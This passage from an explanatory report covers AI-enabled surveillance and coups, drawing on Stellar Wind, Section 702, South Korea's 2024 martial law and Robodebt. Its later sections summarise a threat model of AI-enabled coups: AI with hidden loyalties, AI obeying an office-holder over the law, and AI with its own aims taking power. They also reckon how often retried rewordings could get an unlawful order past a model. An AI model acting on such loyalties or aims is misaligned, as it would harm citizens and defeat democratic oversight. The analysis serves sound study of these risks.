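Prices for a given level of ability have tended to fall, so a government could probably pay less in late 2026. The example leaves out the cost of obtaining and storing the messages and checking what the model finds.

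Checking the people an AI model flags can be expensive. Suppose a government uses a model to screen a million people, 100 of whom are planning an attack. If the model spots 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 10,100 people, of whom only 90 are planning an attack. If an analyst needs an hour to check each person, the government has to pay for about 10,100 hours of work.

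If an equally accurate model looked for people who dislike the government, and 200,000 of the million did, it would list 188,000 people, about 96% of them correctly. AI surveillance of this kind is much better suited to finding a government's critics than to finding terrorists, because critics are far more common. A government that only wants to frighten its critics can also tolerate more mistakes than one that has to prove a case in court.

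### Data that agencies can buy or share

American agencies can buy much of the data used for AI surveillance without a warrant. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires them to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before demanding certain data from a communications company, but it does not cover data brokers, which collect and resell personal information. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a brief by the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT, describes what the Pentagon has bought. The Defense Intelligence Agency bought location data from phones in the United States and needed only internal approval to search it. Military customers also bought data from a company that had paid app developers to include its tracking code, and a popular Muslim prayer app was among its sources.

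In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to get seven days of a person's past locations from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency considers this a narrow decision that does not address purchases of such data. The government's power to arrest people is a reason to restrict its purchases, even though it seems odd to forbid it to buy what any advertiser can. Don Bell of the Project on Government Oversight, quoted in Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026), compares these purchases to a police officer paying a landlord to let him into an apartment.

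Location records often come without names. In a brief, the ACLU and CDT say that AI can match devices to people faster than any analyst can, and add those people's browsing records and social media posts. The brief is advocacy, but the arithmetic above supports the claim about speed.

Agencies can also share data they already hold. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts this but exempts law enforcement requests and "routine uses" that an agency defines for itself. In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified records more freely to find waste and fraud. Comparing databases is a sensible way to stop pension payments to dead people. But in April the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to help the immigration authorities find people, and its acting head resigned soon afterwards. The IRS gave those authorities about 47,000 addresses before a federal judge blocked further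 sharing in November 2025. Tax records have stronger legal protection than most government data, so other databases may be easier to link.

### Stellar Wind

The limits on surveillance also depend on who interprets the law. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA's director asked Michael Hayden, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), whether he could do more against terrorism. Hayden said he could not under existing law, then listed what would be useful and feasible with more authority. His list became the basis of a secret programme, codenamed Stellar Wind, according to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009).

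In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 required. The NSA did this when it believed that one party had links to al-Qaeda. It also collected records of Americans' phone calls and internet use in bulk, but the public learned of this only much later.

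Bush personally decided which officials outside the surveillance programme could know about it. John Ashcroft, the attorney general, approved the programme on the day he first heard of it. *Bush surveillance program was massive* (2009) reports that until March 2004 Ashcroft did not know exactly what it did beyond wiretapping. A single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the opinions that declared it legal, and his supervisor did not know he was writing them. Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to order searches for national security. He did not mention the Supreme Court's leading case on presidential power in wartime, or the part of FISA that allows surveillance without a warrant for only 15 days after a declaration of war.

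Bush renewed the programme about every 45 days, each time on the basis of a memo about the terrorist threat. Staff came to call these the "scary memos". If a draft did not make a compelling case, CIA lawyers asked the analysts for more threat information or revisions. The intelligence directors signed every memo, which is unsurprising because the lawyers reviewing the drafts were also helping to strengthen them.

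The White House and Hayden began briefing selected members of Congress about the programme on 25 October 2001. They held 17 briefings before it became public in 2005, according to Benson and Frieden (2009), and Hayden said that no member had urged him to stop. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves wiretaps under FISA, but at first the presiding judge was the only one of its judges who knew about the programme.

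Yoo left in 2003, and the lawyers who took over his work found serious faults in his opinions. In March 2004, with Ashcroft in hospital, his deputy James Comey refused to approve the next renewal. The White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and Bush's chief of staff went to Ashcroft's bedside to ask for his approval, but he refused too. Bush renewed the programme anyway, with Gonzales's signature in place of the Justice Department's. Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and several other officials then prepared to resign. Bush met Comey and Mueller the next day and agreed to change the programme.

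No law required the Justice Department's approval, so the officials' influence came from what their resignations would have revealed in an election year. They objected to only part of the programme, and much of it continued. The surveillance court approved the bulk collection of internet records in July 2004 and of phone records in 2006, and the interception of messages in January 2007. Congress passed a temporary law later that year and a longer-lasting one, the FISA Amendments Act, in 2008. That act gave the government much of the power Bush had taken without asking, but under rules that a court had to approve.

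### Section 702 in late 2026

Section 702 of FISA, the main power in the 2008 act, lets agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect the exchange. The FBI can later search the collected messages for that American's name or email address without a warrant.

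The FBI has misused these searches. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a blog post by Locke Step in favour of warrants, cites a 2022 court opinion that recorded more than 278,000 improper searches. They included searches for people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The government maintains that it needs no warrant to search messages it has lawfully collected. A federal judge in Brooklyn disagreed in one case, but still let prosecutors use the evidence.

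Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals remain valid until their own expiry dates, and that the surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Unless Congress acts, the government will then generally need an individual order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

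The House voted in April to renew Section 702 until 2029, but the Senate refused in June to take up the bill, as Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* recounts. In November the attorney general and the heads of intelligence asked Congress to act before the new Democratic majorities take office. Some senior Democrats agree, including Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Supporters want to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, whose negotiators had not decided by 18 November whether to include it. More than two dozen civil society groups object that attaching it would deny legislators a separate vote on warrants.

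In June, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to draft an executive order to replace the expired powers "if necessary". Stellar Wind also began with a presidential order that replaced a statute, so the request shows how easily a president could return to surveillance on presidential authority alone after Congress deliberately refused to authorize it.

### Britain's judicial commissioners

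Britain gives its intelligence agencies surveillance powers at least as broad as those of their American counterparts, but requires a judge's approval first. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the agencies can intercept international communications in bulk and keep large datasets about people, most of whom are of no interest to them. A minister issues each warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who holds or has held senior judicial office, must approve it before it takes effect. To read the content of intercepted messages from someone known to be in Britain, the agencies need a further warrant for that person, approved in the same way. American privacy groups have sought a similar requirement for years.

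The rule does not cover records of who contacted whom, or searches of the large datasets. Since 2024, an agency has been able to add less sensitive datasets by itself if a commissioner has already approved their category. Commissioners also depend on what the agencies tell them. In 2023 a British tribunal found that MI5, the domestic security service, had kept data unlawfully for years, and that the Home Office had continued to approve warrants without making adequate enquiries. The British system would have made a secret programme like Stellar Wind harder to start, but a judge who approves a warrant doesn't necessarily learn what happens to the data afterwards.

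### Surveillance and protest

The best evidence that AI surveillance can suppress opposition comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest with data on almost three million government contracts. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area. To test whether the technology worked, they used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. In places that had already bought a lot of the technology, weather that favoured protest led to less unrest than elsewhere. Companies that won these contracts also produced about 49% more software in the following two years, so repression and innovation supported each other.

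The weather test is indirect because Beraja and his co-authors say they cannot directly estimate the effect of facial recognition on unrest. Places that bought facial recognition may also have added police officers or censored more. The paper's data on unrest comes from news reports, so better censorship could lower the number of protests recorded without preventing any.

Fear of surveillance can change behaviour in democracies too. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism from January 2012 to August 2014. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the extent of the agency's surveillance. Monthly views of the articles had risen to about 3 million, but they fell to 2.2 million within two months and did not recover during the study. Fading interest in the Boston Marathon bombing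 that April may explain part of the fall, and reading about terrorism is very different from joining a protest. Still, many readers seem to have stopped reading the articles even though they had no particular reason to expect punishment.

The Chinese result depends partly on the police being able to detain protesters with little fear of judges or newspapers. In London or Chicago, a protester whom the police identify has usually committed no crime, so identification alone should deter fewer people in a democracy, though it could be enough to deter an immigrant who fears deportation. The incentive to buy surveillance after unrest is more likely to carry over to democracies, because elected mayors also want to prevent unrest, but Beraja and his co-authors did not test this.

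### Licence-plate readers and five other systems

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI surveillance systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, and suggests that their design transfers easily between regimes. It uses audits, procurement notices, leaked material and journalism to follow each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state. In both democracies and autocracies, it found features that enable authoritarian practices, such as links between civilian databases and policing, or safeguards that nobody enforces.

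Moscow's system began as a way to pay metro fares by facial recognition. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, and some former protesters said they were arrested before major holidays even though they had not planned to protest. In Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the government has detained Uyghurs on a large scale, the government used sophisticated cameras but chose whom to detain by simple rules. A government doesn't need frontier AI to do serious harm, and a later government may repurpose a system built for an ordinary use.

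In the United States, a network of cameras made by the private company Flock Safety reads licence plates. Mother Jones puts the number of cameras at 120,000, and Sania and colleagues report that the network covers more than 6,000 cities. Police departments, businesses and homeowners' associations buy the cameras and own the data they collect, and many share it. Police must record a reason for each search, but investigations found entries so vague that an auditor could learn little from them. Federal agencies have also obtained data through informal arrangements with local police, avoiding state laws meant to stop such sharing.

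Sania and colleagues argue that such a fragmented system is hard to control because nobody is clearly responsible for it. However, fragmentation also gives voters more places to object. In November 2026, cities across the country voted to remove Flock cameras or to require public approval for new ones. Voters could not have done this to a single federal network, although a town that removes its cameras cannot stop neighbouring towns from recording its residents' cars.

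The paper cannot show that AI makes democracies more authoritarian, because it covers only six systems, which differ greatly in scale and purpose, and it examines harmful features but leaves protective ones to later research. One case ended reassuringly, when Amsterdam dropped its software for detecting welfare fraud after tests found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often and performed worse than the existing method.

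### The case for surveillance

Most people want their government to read the messages of foreign spies and terrorists. The US government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026). The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that losing it would increase the risk to American forces (Senate Republican Leader, *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*, 2026). Officials also credit it with stopping a planned attack on a Taylor Swift concert in 2024. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the NSA, told CyberScoop that it is valuable against foreign hackers, but that adversaries learn what it can do from each success the government publishes (*The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain*, 2026).

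Intelligence agencies object to warrants mainly because of the delay. If a foreign hacker is inside an American hospital's network, an analyst may need to search for the hospital's data at once, before having the evidence a judge would want. AI strengthens this argument because faster, automated attacks leave less time to get a warrant. AI could also make surveillance less intrusive, since software that discards irrelevant messages before any person sees them exposes fewer secrets than analysts reading them all would.

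The 60% figure shows that officials use the data heavily, but not how much they would miss without it. Stellar Wind's record is a reason for caution, because most of the intelligence officials whom the inspectors general interviewed "had difficulty citing specific instances" in which it had contributed to a success, according to Office of Speaker Pelosi's *IGs Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program*. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, assessed two later programmes. It found Section 702 valuable, but could not identify a case in which the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The evidence that surveillance helps is thus much stronger for watching particular foreigners than for collecting everyone's records.

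### Have the restraints worked?

Public disclosure has the clearest record of curbing government surveillance. Secret briefings over more than a decade did not end the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, but Snowden's revelations in 2013 led Congress to end it in 2015.

The FBI's searches for Americans fell sharply as its rules tightened, from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. The bureau changed its own procedures first, and Congress wrote many of the changes into law in April 2024. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told CyberScoop that the reforms had had "a dramatic effect". But the count rose to 7,413 in 2025, and it left out uses of an FBI tool that let staff filter messages they had already retrieved by choosing a participant from a list. Because the bureau did not class these uses as searches, nobody had to justify or approve them. Gerstell says that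 most would probably have complied with the rules, but concedes that there is no data to prove it.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that FBI director Kash Patel has told Congress that over 99% of the bureau's searches follow the rules. That figure does not cover searches the bureau did not log. In March 2026, the surveillance court objected to the filters but approved another year of collection. WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* reports that the administration missed its own September deadline for publishing the ruling. Legislators were therefore debating the law's renewal without a public account of how the government had broken its rules.

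Warrants leave better evidence for later review. A court approved the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, even though they contained 17 significant errors and omissions. An FBI lawyer who altered an email later pleaded guilty. Locke Step argues that the case shows the value of requiring a judge's approval, because an inspector general could find the errors only by reading what agents had sworn to. Some people conclude instead that such approval is worthless.

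AI will make the dispute over filters harder to settle. American rules on searching Section 702 data are written for searches in which a person types in a name, and an auditor can later count and question those searches. A model can read every message and rank every sender without being given a name. The FBI could count that as one search or many, or claim, as it did with the filter, that it is not a search at all. Congress could remove the ambiguity by treating any automated analysis that singles out an American as a search for that person and requiring the software to log it.

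## Replacing soldiers and civil servants who can refuse orders

James Comey and his colleagues forced a change to the Stellar Wind surveillance programme in 2004 just by preparing to resign. Every government depends on its staff, and that dependence can restrain a leader even when legislators don't know what the leader is doing and no court has a case to decide.

Officials and soldiers seldom refuse an order openly. More often they ask for it in writing, consult a lawyer, work slowly or do only what it literally requires. Soldiers have particular reason to be cautious, because in most democracies they must refuse a plainly illegal order but can go to prison for refusing a lawful one.

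Refusal can also obstruct a legitimate government. If voters elect a party that promised to cut farm subsidies, a civil servant who stalls because he likes the subsidies is overruling the voters. Refusal therefore protects democracy only if people refuse unlawful orders much more often than lawful ones. Many ministers would want software that carried out every instruction simply because it would end the obstruction, but it would also end the protection against unlawful orders.

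### Coups as a problem of coordination

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000 for his book *Seizing Power* (2014), and examined seven attempts in Ghana in detail. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* summarises his argument that a coup is a coordination game. Each officer wants to do what the others are doing, because the losers may face prison or death, so each acts on a guess about what the others will do. Singh rejects the idea that the stronger side wins a coup, as in a battle, or that the more popular side wins, as in an election.

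Coup plotters therefore try to make their success look inevitable. They often seize the main radio station and announce that the army is already with them, whether or not it is. According to Australian Outlook, Singh calls this "making a fact" and finds that coups by senior officers succeed more often.

One person's reluctance can stop a coup. In an invented example, ten commanders each decide whether to join based on how many others already have. One will join whatever happens, another once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to nine, so all ten join. If the commander who was waiting for one person waits for two instead, the coup stops with a single member, although the other nine commanders are no more loyal to the government than before.

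Something like this happened in Moscow in August 1991, when senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin and his allies spread the message that the plotters had no support and that soldiers were deserting them. According to a review of Singh's book in War on the Rocks, the plotters became almost certain their troops would disobey and cancelled their attack on the parliament at the last moment.

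A machine with fixed instructions follows them regardless of who is winning. A leader whose forces were mostly such machines would need to convince only the people still serving in them.

### South Korea, 3 December 2024

The best recent evidence about officials and soldiers refusing orders in a rich democracy comes from South Korea. At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, claiming that the opposition contained "anti-state forces". The opposition controlled the National Assembly and had been blocking his budget and impeaching his officials. His decree banned all activity by the Assembly and by political parties. But the constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it, so Yoon had to make sure that fewer than 151 voted to lift it.

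He and his commanders gave a series of orders that night. The table draws on the Constitutional Court's judgment, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), and on legal scholar Won's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025).

| Order | Who received it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Let military helicopters fly over Seoul | Colonel Kim Moon-sang | Refused three times |
| Remove legislators from the Assembly | Colonel Cho Sung-hyun | Told troops to wait on the far side of a bridge |
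| Help arrest politicians | Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service | Did not carry it out |
| Search the election commission's servers | Legal officers of the counterintelligence command | All seven objected |
| Seal off the Assembly | Police | Obeyed |
| Enter the election commission | Other soldiers | Obeyed |

Colonel Kim withheld permission because nobody would tell him clearly what the flights were for. Won estimates that Kim's refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. Soldiers who reached the Assembly broke windows to get in, and Yoon ordered commanders to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside". The soldiers did not fire on anyone. Regan, Seo and Bae (2026), in *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*, describe how citizens, legislators and parliamentary staff barricaded the entrances on live television. The troops hesitated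 in front of unarmed people, and The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* suggests this was partly because the younger soldiers had grown up with films and novels about their country's military rule.

At 01:02, the 190 legislators who had got inside voted unanimously to end martial law. They had only 39 more votes than they needed, so a delay of 40 minutes may well have mattered. Yoon gave way at about 04:30. The Constitutional Court later found that the vote was possible only because the public resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

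### Those who obeyed

Some soldiers and police did act against democratic institutions that night. The troops who went to the election commission blocked the entrance, took the phones of the staff on duty and recorded the computer systems, all without a warrant. The police sealed the Assembly, so some legislators had to climb over walls and others never got in. One army corps stayed in its barracks after its legal director called the order illegal, but other corps sent troops.

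Some of Yoon's guards and soldiers kept obeying him after martial law ended. On 3 January 2025, about 200 of them stopped investigators from arresting him at his residence. When the police returned in much greater numbers twelve days later, most of the guards stood aside. Their view of the law had probably changed little by then, but they could see which side was going to win, as Singh's theory would predict.

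Martial law in South Korea was far worse in 1980, under General Chun Doo-hwan, than in 2024. That May, paratroopers in the city of Gwangju beat and shot civilians, killing well over a hundred. In 1952 the president ignored the Assembly's resolution to lift martial law, according to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*. The Assembly's vote was effective in 2024 because soldiers and officials accepted the result.

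### The legal outcome

The Assembly impeached Yoon eleven days after he declared martial law, and in April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. For the judges, the core of the case was that he had sent troops to the Assembly, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026). Yoon still denies that declaring martial law was an insurrection. An appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

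Another of Yoon's sentences became final in July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld seven years in prison, partly for using his guards to resist arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). A further case concerns drones that flew over Pyongyang in October 2024. Prosecutors say Yoon wanted to provoke North Korea into giving him a pretext for martial law, while his lawyers call the flights a response to North Korean balloons carrying rubbish. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that the appellate court reduced his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026. Soldiers carried out the drone operation out of public view, with none of the hesitation they later showed at the Assembly.

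The courts also punished people who had obeyed. The former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, received 30 years for his part in the insurrection, and the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, received 12, although Cho had declined to help with the arrests. Koo reports in *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection* that the court acquitted two other defendants for lack of evidence. The next Korean officer who gets such an order will know about these sentences. As Veitch argued, the threat of prison cannot deter software, but it can still deter the person who instructs it.

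### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose an order needs the cooperation of *n* people, each of whom refuses with probability *q*, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they all decide independently, the probability that the order gets through is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing, an order that needs 50 people to comply is carried out about 8% of the time. If software does the work of 45 of them, the order needs only five people and is carried out about 77% of the time, even though each person is as likely to refuse as before.

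The weakest assumption in this calculation is that people decide independently. They judge the same order from much the same information, so they tend to be fooled or alarmed together. Suppose that half of all unlawful orders look routine and each person refuses only 1% of them, while the other half look plainly illegal and each person refuses 9%. The average refusal rate is still 5%, but the large group is now a much weaker barrier.

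| People whose cooperation the order needs | It gets through if they decide independently | It gets through if half of such orders look routine |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 31% |
| 5 | 77% | 79% |
| 1 | 95% | 95% |

Singh's theory implies that people's decisions are even more closely connected, because officers deliberately copy one another. A visible refusal can therefore lead many others to refuse, until a visible success stops them.

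One refusal is rarely enough to stop an order. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and his army went in under other officers. Leaders also choose whom to ask. According to one commander's testimony, Yoon's defence minister spoke against martial law in March 2024. That September, Yoon replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun, an old school acquaintance. A leader who spends months selecting the 50 people he needs may face a refusal rate well below 5%.

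The percentages are therefore illustrations, not forecasts. They show that involving fewer people can help a would-be autocrat even if no one's loyalty changes.

Copies of one AI model are an extreme case of dependence because they have the same training. If 50 copies receive the same order in the same words, they may all refuse or all comply. If they always acted together and had a 5% chance of refusing, the order would be carried out 95% of the time, as it would with a single person with the same chance of refusing. The model would have to refuse 92% of the time to block the order as often as 50 people who each had an independent 5% chance of refusing, if one refusal were enough to block it.

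That is demanding but not absurd, and a model that refused 99% of unlawful orders would be a better barrier than the 50 people. Much would depend on how often someone could try again. If a model refused each attempt 99% of the time and the attempts were independent, a leader who tried 69 wordings of an order would have about an even chance of getting it through. Each repeated request to Colonel Kim took the plotters time and must have made him more suspicious. A model with no memory of earlier attempts would be no more likely to refuse the later ones.

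Copies of a model may not behave identically, because they can see different parts of a task and their output is usually somewhat random. But dividing a task among them might also hide its purpose, since a copy that orders fuel for a convoy may have no information about where the convoy is going. Human clerks may be told just as little, but they can learn more from the news and from each other.

### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

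In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power illegitimately, using AI for work that once needed many human supporters. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this could happen even in an established democracy, and they identify three risk factors.

- AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be loyal to whoever holds an office, such as a president, and obey that person even when the law forbids it.
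- AI systems could have hidden loyalties, so that they appeared to serve an institution while serving someone else.
- A few company executives or officials could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or designing weapons.

Loyalty to an office-holder is the most relevant of these to a democratic state, because it could come about openly and for respectable reasons. Davidson and his co-authors imagine a government that buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The designers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody settles which takes priority. Because of that omission, the robots might help him if he tried to close the legislature years later.

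It is hard to say what the designers should have done. Civilian control of the armed forces normally means that soldiers obey the elected leader, and few people would want a robot that debated every instruction. But in a constitutional crisis, the president, the legislature and the courts may each claim to be acting lawfully. Yoon's declaration of martial law used a power that the constitution gives to presidents, and the officers who resisted it had minutes to decide that he was abusing it.

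A company or government may keep a dangerous model from the public to stop criminals from misusing it. But restricting access also makes it harder for rival groups to keep each other in check, as they could if everyone had comparable AI. This concern applies to company leaders as well as presidents, so keeping AI away from the government would not remove it.

Davidson and his co-authors note that mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Machines could weaken that protection even if only part of the armed forces were automated, because some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed out of the way.

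Their argument rests on reasoning and invented scenarios, since no AI-enabled coup has taken place. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers. In 2025 they thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years, but they acknowledged broad disagreement. Someone who expects slower progress can accept the whole argument and still think the danger is distant.

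### The slow replacement of officials' discretion

A coup is over in hours or days, depends on force or the threat of it, and is usually obvious. Over many years, a government can also lose the people who might refuse orders, one office at a time, without breaking any law or planning to seize power.

Most officials have some discretion in how they apply rules to individual people. A tax inspector with a thousand suspicious returns and time for fifty has to choose which to examine. If a minister wanted her to start with his critics, he would have to tell her, and she could object or call a reporter. Once software ranks the returns, the minister needs only the cooperation of whoever controls the ranking. Inspectors would receive a list and have no particular reason to question it.

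In 2002, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis reported that computers had taken over decisions about individuals in the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Discretion had moved from the officials who dealt with the public to the people who designed the systems. The rules were simple enough for ordinary software, but AI could extend this change to decisions that used to need human judgement.

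Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows what can happen when officials no longer check each decision. From 2015, the government used software to compare welfare recipients' reported income with tax records, and demanded money back when the two didn't match. But the software spread annual earnings evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. At its height, the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases staff had previously examined in a year. Government lawyers had warned in advance that the method might be unlawful, and some front-line staff complained, but the letters could now go out without their agreement. The government had pursued more than 400,000 people by the time it abandoned the method in 2019, after a legal challenge.

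Nobody designed Robodebt to punish opponents, and courts and a public inquiry eventually exposed it. A government with worse intentions could use automation to enforce the law selectively against its opponents. Davidson and his co-authors point out that governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. Many owners break city building rules, for example. If software could detect all of the violations, the mayor could choose which owners to prosecute, and each prosecution would be lawful.

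They are especially worried about replacing staff in institutions that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. In South Korea, soldiers had to go to the election commission and take the employees' phones, which left witnesses. A president who already controlled the commission's software might not have needed to send anyone.

Governments still have good reasons to reduce officials' discretion, because some officials take bribes or treat members of one ethnic group worse than others. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would take over decisions on public contracts, so that companies could no longer buy them. A citizen who has to bribe a clerk for a permit gains very little from that clerk's theoretical ability to resist a dictator. But a reform against petty corruption may also remove an obstacle to a much larger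 abuse, and voters will notice the drop in corruption long before they notice that the obstacle is gone.

### How far automation has gone by late 2026

Governments have automated parts of many jobs but have replaced few of the people who could refuse an important order. The United States still has about 1.3 million active-duty troops and about two million civilian federal employees. A president who wanted to close Congress by force in December 2026 would need human soldiers.

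Armed forces have gone furthest in automating analysis and planning. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that defence contractors have built command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes how to attack targets. Several have partnered with leading AI companies. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for joint command relies on AI to sort incoming information for commanders, and also aims to connect nuclear command and communications to the same effort. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still recommending that the Pentagon create a framework to measure its progress, so confident claims about that progress warrant caution.

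In Ukraine, units have attacked Russian positions using only drones and ground robots, but people operated those machines from a distance. A remote operator can still refuse an order, but does not face angry citizens in person, as the young soldiers in Seoul did. That encounter seems to have affected them. An operator 50 kilometres away might find it easier to comply, or might feel safer refusing because no officer is standing beside him with a gun.

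Civilian agencies have used ordinary software for decades to make routine decisions, such as issuing tax bills and speeding fines. Language models mostly add to this by helping staff search, summarise and draft. A ministry that uses them this way still has as many people who could refuse an order, as long as it doesn't cut staff. The Pentagon's request for about $55 billion for autonomous warfare in a single year suggests that the armed forces, at least, intend to use AI for more than assisting staff.

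### Objections to the danger

Machines still need people. Drones need batteries, repairs and ammunition, and data centers need electricity and spare parts. The mechanics and power workers who provide these could refuse, and a ruler might find them harder to replace than clerks.

This is a good objection to the idea that a small group could govern indefinitely without popular support, but it is weaker against a sudden coup. Yoon's attempt lasted about six hours, and a drone with a full battery can go that long without a mechanic. Mechanics also have no way of knowing what a drone will do after they service it. Maintenance staff would probably strike only after the seizure of power, when the new rulers could already punish them. In the longer run, Davidson and his co-authors expect robots to do this work too, but that is among the more speculative parts of their argument.

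Rival agencies are a more immediate obstacle. No democratic leader commands a single unified force, because police, armed services, intelligence agencies and regional governments have separate chiefs and often dislike one another. In South Korea, the anti-corruption office and the police eventually got past President Yoon's guards. An obedient drone unit would have been little use to him if a larger force had surrounded it.

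Rivalry helps only if the other agencies act, and Singh's theory suggests they may wait to see who is winning. Automation could also make agencies less separate than they look. If the army, the police and the intelligence service all use the same company's model, a flaw in it or an instruction from whoever controls it could affect all of them at once. Davidson and his co-authors similarly suggest that officers who consulted the same system for military advice might all be told that resistance was hopeless.

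AI might also be better than people at refusing unlawful orders. It doesn't face the pressures that deter soldiers from disobeying, such as the risk to their careers and perhaps their lives, or the need to support a family. Engineers can test it on thousands of unlawful orders before deployment, which no army can do with its recruits. Davidson and his co-authors expect considerable pressure for government AI to obey the law as well as its user. If law-following AI had controlled the police barriers around South Korea's National Assembly during the December 2024 martial law crisis, every legislator might have been able to enter.

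This is the most hopeful of the objections, and it changes the question from whether machines replace people to who decides what the machines will refuse. Colonel Kim's sense of what was suspicious came from his life and career, and Yoon could not have changed it the week before. A government that controls a model's training or instructions could change what the model refuses, possibly in every copy on the same day, and the model's greater reliability would then benefit whoever made the last change.

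Plotters would face that uncertainty too. A general planning a coup can sound out a colleague and judge his reaction, but he would find it much harder to know whether 10,000 machines would obey an order that nobody had given them before, and a realistic test might expose him. The system could refuse at the decisive moment or report him to the legislature. Davidson and his co-authors add a more exotic risk, that an AI system with aims of its own might help a group take power and then take it from them. They think people would be less likely to attempt a coup with AI that was obviously unreliable.

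Doubts about their troops did stop the Soviet plotters in 1991, but people who attempt coups accept odds that most people would consider very poor. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that about half of all coups succeed because plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of execution, then act immediately. A president who was only 60% sure that the machines would obey him might therefore still attempt a coup.

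## Who should hold advanced AI: government, companies or several bodies

If machines replace the soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, more depends on who controls the machines. An elected president or a chief executive might abuse that control, and taking it from one can mean giving it to the other. Most proposals are versions of four arrangements. A government could merge the leading developers into one national project, let several companies compete under binding rules, or leave the companies mostly alone. Alternatively, a group of governments could set up an international body.

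The last column of the table is a judgement, because nobody has tried any of these arrangements with AI much more capable than today's.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can see inside | Who can stop it | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
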